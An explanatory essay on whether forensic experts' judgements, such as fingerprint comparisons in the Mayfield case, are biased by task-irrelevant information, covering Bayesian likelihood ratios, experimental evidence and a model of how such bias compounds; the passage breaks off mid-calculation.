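# Can later reasoning correct an expert judgement biased by irrelevant information?

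## What is task-irrelevant information, and how can a true fact be irrelevant?

Task-irrelevant information has no bearing on the expert's task, although it may be true and may matter to the wider case. For example, a fingerprint examiner may hear that the suspect has confessed, or a toxicologist may know which nurse was on duty when the patient died. When such facts shift the expert's judgement, forensic scientists call the effect contextual bias. The problem also arises in medicine and in research generally, but forensic scientists have analysed it most fully, especially for fingerprints, where the conclusion depends largely on the examiner's judgement. Much of the discussion goes back to the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004, which investigators documented in unusual detail.

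### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people and injured more than 1,400. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to the FBI through Interpol. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what happened next. An FBI examiner marked features on one of the prints and searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The computer returned 20 candidates from the criminal file, and he decided that the fourth matched. At that point he knew only the candidate's FBI number and that the print came from a left index finger. The candidate was Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience verified the match, and the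 head of the unit agreed with it. At least two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither studied them for long.

The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and soon learned that he was a Muslim, had married an Egyptian immigrant and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and a court-appointed expert who checked the fingerprint agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police, meanwhile, had matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield after 14 days in custody, and the FBI later apologised. The Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011),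 repeated the finding that the examiners had committed no intentional misconduct and had broken no explicit laboratory procedure.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General named six main causes of the error. One was that as many as ten features of the print on the bag fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, a coincidence that large databases make more likely. The rest were failures of method. The examiners relied on tiny details such as pores, accepted similarities of poor quality, and explained away differences, including a whole section of the print that did not fit Mayfield, which they attributed to a separate touch. They did not properly re-examine the print after the Spanish objection. They also reasoned "backward" from Mayfield's clear print to the murky one on the bag.

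The first examiner's markings show the backward reasoning. According to the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, he marked seven features for the computer search before he saw any candidate. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed his reading of five of them, each time bringing it closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's fingerprints later showed that the examiner's original reading was right for four of those five. The examiner also charted five other features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger.

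The influence of colleagues is harder to establish. The verifier knew that another examiner had already made the identification, but he declined an interview. The head of the unit admitted that his high regard for the other two examiners had biased his review. A panel of outside fingerprint specialists described the verifier's and the unit head's examinations as "tainted" by knowledge of the first conclusion. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this about the verifier, and gave weight to the same result from the court's expert, who had no colleagues at the FBI. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the court's expert still knew the FBI's conclusion, even though he was free of pressure from colleagues. By his own account, eight agreeing features moved his mind "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

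Nobody in the laboratory knew Mayfield's religion when the examiners made and verified the identification, although accounts of the case often list it among the causes of the false match. By the time the Spanish police objected, the examiners knew about both his religion and his client. The head of the unit conceded that the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American television advertising. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's religion and client probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the identification, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

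Mayfield's faith and client list were facts, and a detective investigating a terrorist attack might well have wanted to know about his contacts. To see how these facts were still irrelevant to the fingerprint, it helps to separate two things that information can do.

### Odds and the strength of evidence

An examiner compares a print of unknown origin, called the trace, with a print from a known person, called the reference sample. The two hypotheses are that the suspect left the trace and that someone else did. The odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other.

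Take an invented case. A trace turns up in a room to which 101 people had access, the suspect among them, and so far nothing singles him out. The prior odds, those that hold before anyone compares the prints, are 1 to 100. The examiner now finds a degree of agreement that she would expect in 90 per cent of comparisons if the same finger made both prints, and in 0.09 per cent if different fingers did. Dividing the one figure by the other gives 1,000. This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after the comparison:

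posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here that is 1/100 × 1,000, or 10 to 1 in favour of the suspect, a probability of about 91 per cent. If 100,000 other people had had access to the room, the same prints with the same likelihood ratio would have left odds of 100 to 1 against him. The comparison contributes the likelihood ratio, while the prior odds come from all the other evidence.

Scholars differ on how much of this calculation the examiner should do. Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2021), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, have examiners start from neutral prior odds, with every possible source equally likely, and work through to posterior odds. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, explains that examiners in some jurisdictions, particularly in Europe, may report the likelihood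 ratio itself. On the accompanying verbal scale, a ratio of 100 often counts as "moderate support" and a million as "extremely strong support". American fingerprint examiners usually report one of three conclusions: identification, exclusion or inconclusive. To report an identification, they must still judge the ratio to be high enough, and Thompson points out that they do this in their heads, without recorded measurements or objective rules. Other facts can easily influence a judgement made this way.

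### The definition

The standard definition comes from *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement adopted in 2015 by the National Commission on Forensic Science, a US federal advisory body. Information is task-relevant if an analyst who correctly applies an accepted method needs it to draw conclusions about the hypotheses from the physical evidence submitted for examination. A fact that supports a conclusion only in some other way is task-irrelevant, however strong the support.

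In a technical appendix the Commission put the point more exactly: information is relevant if it could help the examiner assess how probable the evidence is under either hypothesis. The two versions do not quite coincide, since a fact can help without being necessary. Later writers have mostly built on the appendix, and Thompson turns it into equations. Let E be the observed features of the two prints, H the hypothesis that they share a source, A the alternative, and I the extra information. Then I is task-irrelevant if

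P(E | H, I) = P(E | H) and P(E | A, I) = P(E | A)

where P(E | H) stands for the probability of seeing those features if H is true. If learning I changes either probability, I is task-relevant.

The fact that a print came from a curved surface passes this test of relevance. A finger leaves a wider print on a bottle than on a table, and an examiner who does not know about the bottle may take the extra width for a sign of a different finger. Knowing about it changes P(E | H) and helps her read the prints better. Thompson gives similar examples, such as knowing that police collected the suspect's shoe six months after the shoeprint was left, so the sole had time to wear, or that the writer of a disputed signature may have been drunk.

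Now suppose the examiner in the invented case learns that the suspect has confessed. The two prints should look alike if the suspect left the trace and differ if he did not, whether or not he confessed. So the two figures stay at 90 and 0.09 per cent, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1,000.

The confession changes the prior odds, which are the odds before the fingerprint comparison. Suppose a confession is 20 times more probable from a person who left the trace than from one who did not. The prior odds then rise from 1:100 to 1:5, and the odds after the comparison rise from 10:1 to 200:1. The fact-finder, the judge or jury who combines all the evidence, ought to make this large change, but none of it comes from examining the fingerprints.

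Cuellar and colleagues draw the same contrast in a diagram whose arrows represent causes. An arrow runs from the curvature of a surface to the print because curvature directly affects how the print looks. A criminal record is connected to the similarity of the prints only through the hypothesis that the suspect left the print, because people with a record are more likely to have left a print at a crime scene. Once we assume either that he left it or that he didn't, the connection disappears.

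A criminal record can still be strong evidence of guilt. In an illustration about burglary, *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) assumes that 1 per cent of the population has a prior conviction, compared with 74 per cent of people who commit burglaries in general and 40 per cent of those who commit burglaries in one particular setting. On these figures, a conviction gives a likelihood ratio of 74 in favour of the hypothesis that a person committed some burglary, and 40 in favour of the hypothesis that he committed the specific one. The paper argues that nobody could justify a figure for the specific burglary without knowing its setting. A ratio of 40 would matter in any trial, but it would not change how the two prints look. The first examiner in the Mayfield case opened a record of this kind after he had made the match. It showed a teenage arrest for breaking into a car, on a charge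 the authorities had dropped. He told investigators that nothing in the record had affected his decision.

### Where the line is less obvious

Both halves of Thompson's test are needed. Cuellar and colleagues state their test under the hypothesis of a common source and add that the alternative could take its place, which makes it easy to overlook facts that matter under only one of the two. In the Mayfield case, one such fact was that his name came from a computer search. If Mayfield had left the print, an examiner would learn little from the search about how well it should match his. If someone else had left it, a close resemblance would be much less surprising, because the program picks the most similar prints out of millions. The Inspector General warned of this danger. How investigators found a suspect can therefore be task-relevant, and in this case it was a reason for caution.

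Relevance also depends on the stage of the work and on who is doing it. In the Commission's example, witness statements help a scientist decide what to collect at a crime scene but are irrelevant to interpreting a laboratory test. In a suspected hospital murder, the suspect's access to the patient matters to the lead investigator, but *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) calls it clearly irrelevant to the toxicologist's analysis of a specimen. A DNA analyst doesn't need the suspect's profile to work out which genetic types a mixed sample contains, but does need it to judge whether the suspect could have contributed to the mixture. By the same standard, Mayfield's own fingerprint was irrelevant while the first examiner was deciding what was visible on the bag, and became relevant when he compared it with the print found there.

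A colleague's verdict on the same pair of prints doesn't fit the formula well. The verdict depends on how the prints look, so learning it does change the probability of the evidence, which makes it relevant on a literal reading. The Commission avoids this difficulty by using the example of a colleague who has identified the suspect from a different item. The better reason to withhold the verdict from a verifier is that the second reading is meant to check the first, and it is a weak check if it relies on the first.

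A more basic objection is that if a confession really does make it more likely that the suspect left the print, an examiner who considers it may be right more often. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) raises this possibility and notes that statisticians often prefer biased estimators because their greater precision tends to bring them closer to the true value. Thompson accepts that the examiner may become more accurate but argues that the court may still be worse off, because jurors who hear about both the confession and the identification will treat them as independent evidence. The Commission's own reason is more modest. Weighing a confession requires no expertise in fingerprints and is the job of other people in the justice system. Neither answer depends on the irrelevant fact being false or misleading.

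Under this definition, the examiner should aim for the judgement that the prints alone support. In the invented case, that is a likelihood ratio of 1,000, whether or not she has heard about the confession. The simplest way to protect that figure is to keep the confession from her, but often the detective has already mentioned it or she has seen it in the file. The question is then whether she can get back to that figure, either through further evidence or by reflecting on what she has heard and discounting it. The FBI laboratory had two months, a formal objection from the Spanish police and a meeting in Madrid about the disagreement, but it withdrew the identification only after it had examined another man's fingerprints.

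## How far do irrelevant facts move experts, and does the amount matter?

The Mayfield case cannot show how far irrelevant facts move an examiner, because nobody knows what the same examiners would have concluded without those facts. Experiments can make that comparison by keeping the evidence the same and changing only what examiners are told about the case.

### Fingerprints and DNA

The best-known experiment used the Mayfield case as the irrelevant information. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested without warning at some point in the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who did not know about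 the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each expert their own earlier pair and said that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid bombing. The experts had their usual equipment, unlimited time and instructions to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now declared a definite non-match, one said there was too little information to decide, and one stood by the match.

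No expert in the study re-examined an old pair without the story, so some of the changed judgements could be ordinary inconsistency. The story was also unusually strong. An examiner who believes it has in effect been told the right answer, whereas a confession or a criminal record only makes one answer more likely. Dror and colleagues accept that the story was strong. They defend the small sample by arguing that if they had tested ten times as many experts and nobody else had changed their judgement, about 10 per cent would still have been susceptible. That argument works only if the story caused the changes, which the study can't show without a comparison.

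A second experiment that year, reported in Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), included the comparison. Six experts each judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Half the pairs had been matches and half exclusions, and each half contained both easy and difficult pairs. Four of the eight came with ordinary case information, for example that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the other four came with none. The experts reversed or withdrew their earlier conclusion in four of the 24 decisions with case information (17 per cent) and two of the 24 without (8 per cent).

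That difference is small. If the information had no effect, four or more of the six changes would still fall on that side by chance about one time in three. One expert made three of the changes, and two made none. The experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that ordinary case information changes conclusions. It is more useful as a baseline for the Mayfield experiment. If experts who hear no story change their minds about one time in twelve, ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for four changes in five. *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) later used repeated judgements of this kind to estimate inconsistency and bias separately.

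Fingerprint examiners are also influenced by the order of a computer's list of candidates. In 2012, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues shuffled the results of database searches before giving them to examiners, so a candidate's position in the list carried no information. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), examiners spent more time on the print at the top of the list and judged it a match more often, whether or not it was the right one.

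A sample that mixes several people's DNA can be hard to interpret, though courts tend to regard DNA as more objective than fingerprints. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, by Curley, Munro and colleagues, describes a study that Dror and Hampikian published in 2011, using such a mixture from a real gang rape. One of the rapists had testified against another man in return for a lighter sentence, and the analysts on the case concluded that they could not exclude that man from the mixture. In the study, 17 other analysts interpreted the same material without knowing about the testimony. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

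This is what one would expect if the testimony had swayed the original analysts, but the researchers did not randomly assign who heard about it. The original analysts may have differed from the other 17 in other ways, such as the rules their laboratory followed. The 17 also disagreed among themselves, although none of them had heard about the testimony. In two large exercises, MIX05 with 69 laboratories and MIX13 with 108, interpretations of the same mixtures also varied, most of all for the complex ones. The original analysts could therefore have reached their conclusion because they were readier than most to include a suspect.

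### Faces

Two experiments from 2025 had many more participants, though none were forensic examiners. Stewart and Kukucka studied facial recognition searches, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of similar faces for a human to check. They asked 149 American adults to compare a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates, all presumably innocent. The researchers chose at random which candidate to describe as having convictions for similar crimes, which as having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and which as a former member of the Coast Guard.

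Sixty-five participants correctly chose none of the three. Of the 84 who chose somebody, 43 picked the man with the convictions, compared with the 28 expected from an even split. Yet participants rated his face only slightly more similar to the robber's, at 3.53 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.14 for the Coast Guard veteran. In a second task, each candidate had a random score that supposedly came from the software. Average ratings ranged from 3.20 for the lowest score to 4.21 for the highest, but participants picked the three candidates about equally often. Stewart and Kukucka cannot say why the two tasks gave different results, partly because all the faces were of Black men in the first and of white men in the second. Only 21 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read, and this inattention may be why being in prison at the time, a perfect alibi,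 did not protect a candidate.

The other experiment tested the influence of someone else's verdict. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people 36 short videos of a person walking down a corridor. After each video, participants read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had said that the next photograph did or did not show the same person, or that no super-recogniser had seen it. These verdicts were wrong half the time. Participants then saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it showed the same person. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six.

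| Super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Photograph shows the same person | Photograph shows someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| None | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| No match | 4.53 | 5.00 |

True statements tended to improve accuracy and false ones tended to reduce it. Because the two were equally common, their effects cancelled out, and the type of statement had no significant effect on accuracy overall. A study that reports only average accuracy can therefore miss a bias completely. The same pattern appeared when Stevenage and Bennett gave students a DNA result before a fingerprint comparison. *An inconvenient truth* (Curley, Munro and Lages, 2020) reports that news of a DNA match made the students more accurate when the prints matched and less accurate when they did not.

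These results support the objection that irrelevant facts can make an examiner more accurate, provided that the facts usually point to the correct conclusion. Stewart and Kukucka call that argument "dangerously misguided", partly because, like Thompson, they fear that courts will count the same fact twice.

### Null results and criticism

The most cited summary of the field is *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019), by Cooper and Meterko, researchers at the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people. It covers 29 studies in 14 disciplines. Eleven dealt with fingerprints, and each of the other disciplines had only one to three. In 22 of the studies, the participants included working examiners or trainees. Of these 22, nine found an effect of information about the suspect or the crime, four an effect of how examiners received reference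 samples, and four an effect of an earlier examiner's conclusion. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 too flawed to provide useful evidence.

Several experiments found little or no effect. Hall and Player (2008) tested 70 fingerprint experts from London's Metropolitan Police, with three months to 30 years of experience. Each expert examined a copy of the same poor-quality print on the corner of a £50 note and was randomly given a report of either a forgery or a murder. Those who read about the murder were more likely to say that the report had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions about the print. The volunteers knew they were in a study and may have been more careful than usual. The reports also differed mainly in how upsetting the crime was, and the murder report gave no more reason than the forgery report to think that a particular suspect left the print. The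 experiment therefore tested the effect of emotion more than the effect of evidence against a suspect.

Kerstholt and colleagues did use suggestive information and still found no effect among Dutch examiners, with shoeprints in 2007 and bullets in 2010. These studies were also small, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In *The potential (negative) influence of observational biases at the analysis stage* (2007), students marked the details they could see in eleven fingermarks. Neither a high-profile case nor the presence of a comparison print changed how many details they found. The first FBI examiner in the Mayfield case did revise his markings after he saw Mayfield's print. The student results suggest that such revisions are not automatic, but they don't show that experts' analysis is free of bias at this stage.

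*Justice at Risk* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-finders rather than examiners, but its sample was large, with 679 people in Belgium and the Netherlands across three experiments. Participants read about an assault and a report that rated the defendant's risk of reoffending as low or high, or did not mention it. The risk rating did not change the verdicts or how participants assessed the evidence, but they found the defendant's claim of innocence more credible when the report called him low-risk.

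Curley and colleagues argue in their 2020 critique that the positive studies are also too weak to settle the matter. By their count, 21 studies in Cooper and Meterko's review tested practitioners, and 13 of those tested fewer than 25. The average across all the studies was about 37, raised mainly by one experiment with 192. None of the 29 studies reported how the researchers had randomised the trials. Some omitted the size of the effect or used inappropriate statistical tests, and many did not hide the purpose of the research from participants. Curley and colleagues also doubt that artificial tasks show how examiners perform in casework, and they call for larger experiments that psychologists and forensic scientists design together.

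It is hard for a study of this question to be both realistic and large. Dror and colleagues tested experts during their normal work, without their knowledge, on prints from real cases, so the complaint about artificial tasks hardly applies. But they could use only experts whose old files they could obtain in secret and who had never seen Mayfield's print, which left five. Researchers can easily find 150 or 200 members of the public, but these people lack an examiner's training and habits. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Stewart and Kukucka cite one direct comparison, by van den Eeden and colleagues, in which biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. They also report some evidence that professional face examiners make more cautious decisions than novices, which would protect them from some errors.

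The critics argue more convincingly that the effect is exaggerated than that it doesn't exist. Experiments with different weaknesses have found it in several disciplines, among both experts and lay people. But small studies produce erratic estimates, and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones, so the published effects are probably too large on average. There is no reliable figure for how often a fact such as a criminal record changes an examiner's conclusion in ordinary casework.

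### Ambiguous evidence

Most researchers expect irrelevant facts to matter more when the evidence is unclear. Before the Mayfield experiment, Dror and colleagues showed students pairs of fingerprints in emotional and neutral contexts. The emotional context made the students more likely to see a match in ambiguous pairs, but had little effect on pairs that clearly matched or differed. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, five of the six changed decisions involved pairs the experts had originally rated as difficult. The sixth was an easy match that an expert changed to an exclusion after hearing information that suggested the prints didn't match. Stewart and Kukucka list similar findings for distorted bitemarks and inconclusive polygraph charts.

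The usual explanation is that people combine the evidence with what they already expect, and rely more on the expectation when the evidence is weak. A simpler mechanism, a fixed threshold for reporting, could produce the same pattern even if the bias were equally strong every time. Suppose an examiner reports an identification whenever she judges the likelihood ratio to be above 10,000, and a confession makes her overestimate every ratio tenfold. If the prints support a ratio of 3,000, she arrives at 30,000 and reports an identification because of the confession. If they support a ratio of a million, she arrives at ten million, but she would have reported an identification without the confession too.

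Experiments that count changed conclusions would find bias only in the first case. An examiner who shows no bias on clear prints may still have become too confident about them. This matters most in countries where experts report the likelihood ratio itself, because the court then receives the inflated figure in both cases. Some null results are also harder to interpret, because a fact can shift a judgement without moving it into another category.

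The evidence on ambiguity is less consistent than summaries tend to suggest. In the 2025 face experiment, Curley and colleagues showed half the participants sharp videos and half blurred ones. False statements reduced accuracy somewhat more with the blurred videos, but the difference was not statistically significant. De Beuf and colleagues made the evidence in their assault case inconclusive so that risk information could affect the verdicts, but it did not. Ambiguous evidence leaves room for an irrelevant fact to influence a judgement, but the fact must also seem to have some bearing on the answer.

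### What more information does to accuracy and confidence

All these experiments compare judgements made with and without an irrelevant fact, or with one fact instead of another. A real case file often contains several such facts. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that over 40 per cent of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. The same file may also describe a confession or an eyewitness.

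*Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Oskamp, 1965) is the classic study of how judgements change as information accumulates. Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, the life history of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and said how confident they were. Their accuracy was 26 per cent after the first instalment and 28 per cent after the last, while guessing would have given 20 per cent. Their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, and they changed fewer of their answers with each new instalment.

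Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, found a similar gap when people predicted American college football results. As participants received more statistics, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They suggest this happens because people can use only a limited amount of information effectively but do not allow for this when they judge how confident to be.

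These studies bear only indirectly on contextual bias, because the life history and the football statistics were supposed to help with the task and did not all point the same way. But if confidence rises faster than accuracy even with useful material, there is little reason to expect an examiner to become suitably cautious as useless material accumulates. Oskamp's participants also became less willing to revise their answers as they received more information. This suggests that reading further may not correct an expert's early mistake, although Oskamp did not plant any mistakes and so did not test this directly.

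### Facts that point nowhere

Irrelevant facts can alter a judgement even when, unlike a confession or an alibi, they seem to point neither towards the suspect nor away from him. His height and the colour of his car are examples. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that people who had a useful clue about how a person would behave made less extreme predictions when they were also given useless details about that person. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

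An earlier experiment by Shanteau (1975) shows the error especially clearly, because the right answer is easy to calculate. One box contained 70 per cent white beads and 30 per cent red ones, and the proportions in the other were reversed. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each bead back, and participants estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. The first two beads were white. A white bead is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly white box, so with even prior odds

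odds after two white beads = (7/3)² ≈ 5.4, a probability of about 84 per cent.

The next two beads were white and red. The red bead has a likelihood ratio of 3/7, which cancels the white bead's 7/3. The last two beads also cancelled out, so the correct answer stayed at 84 per cent throughout. Participants' average estimates were 69 per cent after two beads, 64 per cent after four and 61 per cent after six. They were too cautious from the start, and their estimates moved closer to 50 per cent after each uninformative pair.

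*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (2015) suggests that people average pieces of evidence when they should combine them. Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios, so an irrelevant fact, which has a ratio of 1, doesn't change the result. Including the same fact in an average moves the result towards "don't know". Averaging also explains why weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower people's belief in it when they already have strong evidence for it, since adding a weaker item lowers the average.

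Irrelevant facts may influence experts partly because people usually assume that whoever tells them something has a reason for doing so. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption is part of why participants give weight to useless information about a product. An examiner who finds a fact in the official request for an examination has even more reason to assume that someone thought it mattered.

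It is also hard to say in advance which facts support neither conclusion. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that the useless details in the 1981 experiments weakened people's predictions by making the person seem less typical of the category. By varying how typical the details were, they could produce dilution, remove it, or reverse it, so that useless details made judgements more extreme. On this account, a detail that fits the popular image of a burglar would make a suspect seem more likely to be guilty, even if it is equally common among burglars and other people.

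An experiment by Smalarz and colleagues, described on the British Psychological Society's website, tested how stereotypes affect fingerprint comparison. Lay participants compared two prints that did not match. The suspect was either a white man, Steve Johnson, or an Asian woman, Mei Lee, and the crime was either identity theft or child molestation. About 70 per cent of participants correctly cleared Mei Lee of either crime, and a similar proportion cleared Johnson of identity theft. But when Johnson was suspected of child molestation, half the participants judged the prints incriminating. The suspect and the crime made much difference only in this combination, which fitted a stereotype that Smalarz and colleagues had identified in an earlier pilot study. One therefore cannot predict the combined effect of two facts by measuring each separately and adding the results.

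Dilution and contextual bias have different consequences for an examiner. In the invented case from the previous section, the prints alone supported a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A confession might lead her to judge it as 5,000, while a page of trivia might lead her to judge it as 300. The confession harms a suspect who is innocent, while the trivia weaken good evidence, whichever side that evidence favours. Irrelevant information also harms decisions when it favours no answer. *Irrelevant Information Interferes With Making Decisions, New Research Reveals* (Gallagher, 2020) describes an experiment with consumer-style choices in which Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay found that irrelevant information slowed people down and led to worse decisions. Participants were willing to pay to have less of it.

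Mixing a biasing fact with many neutral ones would not be a dependable remedy, even if it weakened the bias, because the neutral facts could also weaken the examiner's response to the prints themselves. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment* (2020) notes that people underuse highly valid cues when they see them alongside cues of little or no validity.

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of biasing facts given to forensic experts while keeping the evidence the same. The nearest comparison is between the two fingerprint experiments of 2006, in which four of five decisions changed after the Mayfield story and four of 24 changed after ordinary case information. But those experiments differed in the strength of a single message and in the choice of prints, and neither gave experts increasing numbers of facts. Existing theories predict different results. If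 experts treat each fact as separate evidence, four facts against a suspect should move them further than one. If they average the facts, a weak fact that follows a strong one should reduce the bias. The first fact might also cause nearly all the bias by making the expert expect a match, so that later facts add little. To test these predictions, researchers would need to give comparable groups of examiners the same prints with no irrelevant facts, one, or several, and ask them to rate the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale as well as reach a conclusion.

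## Why does nothing in the arithmetic stop the bias from growing?

Cuellar and colleagues imagine an examiner who combines everything she knows correctly, by Bayes' rule, but has a mistaken belief about what an irrelevant fact, such as a criminal record, implies. They argue that her error increases as she learns more facts of this kind, and that "there is no correction mechanism that will prevent the bias from growing". The mathematics does show that nothing guarantees a correction, but whether the bias grows, and in which direction, depends on which facts she hears and how her beliefs about them are wrong.

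### One irrelevant fact

In the model, the examiner treats everything she learns as evidence, including the irrelevant fact. With E for the prints, I for the fact, and H and A for the two hypotheses as before, her likelihood ratio is

P(E, I | H) / P(E, I | A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to the top and bottom of the fraction splits it into a ratio for the prints and a ratio for the fact:

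[P(E | I, H) / P(E | I, A)] × [P(I | H) / P(I | A)]

If the fact I is task-irrelevant, the ratio for the prints is by definition the same with or without I. The ratio for I measures how many times as often I is true of people who left a trace as of people who did not. In the invented case, the ratio was 1,000 for the prints and 20 for the confession, and multiplying them gives 20,000.

An examiner can study the prints, but she has to get the ratio for the fact from somewhere else. She may rely on her own past cases, on news reports or on a stereotype. Let α be the true share of people with the trait among suspects who left the trace, and β the true share among suspects who did not. Let α* and β* be the shares that the examiner believes. If the suspect has the trait, the bias factor is the believed ratio divided by the true one:

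δ = (α*/β*) / (α/β)

Suppose she thinks a confession is 60 times as probable from a person who left the trace, when the true figure is 20. Then δ is 3, and she arrives at odds of 600 to 1 when the correct odds are 200 to 1. If the suspect lacks the trait, the same formula applies to the shares of people without it:

δ = [(1 − α*)/(1 − β*)] / [(1 − α)/(1 − β)]

Cuellar and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor who tells the examiner that the suspect is Black. They suppose that Black people are equally common among the suspects who left traces and those who did not, so the true ratio is 1 and the information should change nothing. But the examiner believes that Black people are twice as common among those who left traces. She might have picked up this belief from the media, or from a few cases in which she never learned whether she was right.

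The size of the error depends on how common the trait is. In a later simulation, Cuellar and colleagues use a trait with a frequency of 0.15. The examiner then believes that the trait occurs in 30 per cent of the people who left traces and, correctly, in 15 per cent of the others. For a suspect with the trait,

δ = 0.30/0.15 = 2

and for a suspect without it,

δ = 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82

In the invented case, the prints gave odds of 10 to 1. The examiner arrives at 20 to 1 if the suspect has the trait and about 8 to 1 if he does not. Reporting only a likelihood ratio, as some European examiners do, would not help, because that ratio would also double, from 1,000 to 2,000, if the suspect has the trait.

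Nobody has measured δ for a real examiner. For the five experts who heard the Mayfield story in the 2006 experiment, Cuellar and colleagues suggest values of 2 for the three who switched from a match to a non-match, 1.5 for the one who became undecided and 1 for the one who did not change, an average of 1.7. These values can't be right as they stand, because the four experts who changed their conclusions moved away from a match, and the model's definition means their factors should be below 1. A factor of two, or one half, is also far too small to explain a switch from a match to a non-match. Suppose an expert reports a match when the likelihood ratio is above 10,000 and a non-match when it is below 1/100. To move her from one conclusion to the other, the story would have to change her ratio by a factor of more than a million.

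### Several facts

For a single examiner, Cuellar and colleagues work out the case of one fact and then state in two sentences that the bias will continue to increase as she learns more. The missing step is short if the facts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the suspect left the trace, learning one fact tells us nothing about the others. The probability of all the facts together is then the product of their separate probabilities. This holds for the true probabilities and, if the examiner also treats the facts as independent, for those she believes. Dividing one product by the other gives

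δ (all facts) = δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ

Suppose the suspect has five traits, each with a frequency of 0.15, and the examiner makes the same mistake about each. Her combined bias factor is 2⁵, or 32. The odds in the invented case rise from 10:1 to 320:1, and the probability that the suspect left the trace rises from 91 to 99.7 per cent. Her likelihood ratio rises from 1,000 to 32,000. If she reports an identification whenever the ratio is above 10,000, the fourth trait is enough to change her conclusion.

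Nothing in this calculation brings the figure back down. The ratio for the prints is 1,000 whether the ratio for the traits is 1 or 32, so she cannot discover from the prints that her belief about the traits is wrong. A sixth trait would double her odds just as the first did, despite the error she has already made. Checking her working would not help, because it contains no mistake. She would return to a likelihood ratio of 1,000 only if she later learned facts whose bias factors multiplied to 1/32, and no rule of probability ensures that she will.

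Real facts often overlap, and then their ratios cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose a detective tells the examiner that the suspect has confessed, and adds that he is certain of the man's guilt. If the detective is certain only because of the confession, and would be certain after any confession, the second statement adds nothing to the first. The true ratio for the pair is 20. An examiner who treats the statements as separate evidence arrives at 20 × 20, or 400, and has a bias factor of 20, even though she judges each statement correctly on its own. If she notices the overlap, the second statement adds no further bias.

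The model also assumes that people multiply the strengths of separate facts. Experiments on the dilution effect suggest that they often average them instead, in which case five facts that each seem to double the odds would together only double them. The factor of 32 is therefore a prediction about an examiner who calculates perfectly from false beliefs, and a real examiner might arrive at a much smaller one.

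### Which way the errors go

A combined factor of 32 is extreme, even for an expert who calculates perfectly. If each trait has a frequency of 0.15, only about one suspect in 13,000 has all five. About 44 per cent have none of them. For these suspects, five factors of about 0.82 multiply to 0.38, so their odds are little more than a third of the correct value. Cuellar and colleagues do not calculate these figures, but they follow from the model.

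In fact, if the examiner learns about traits chosen at random, and hears whether each is present or absent, her errors balance exactly on average. For one trait, the average bias factor is

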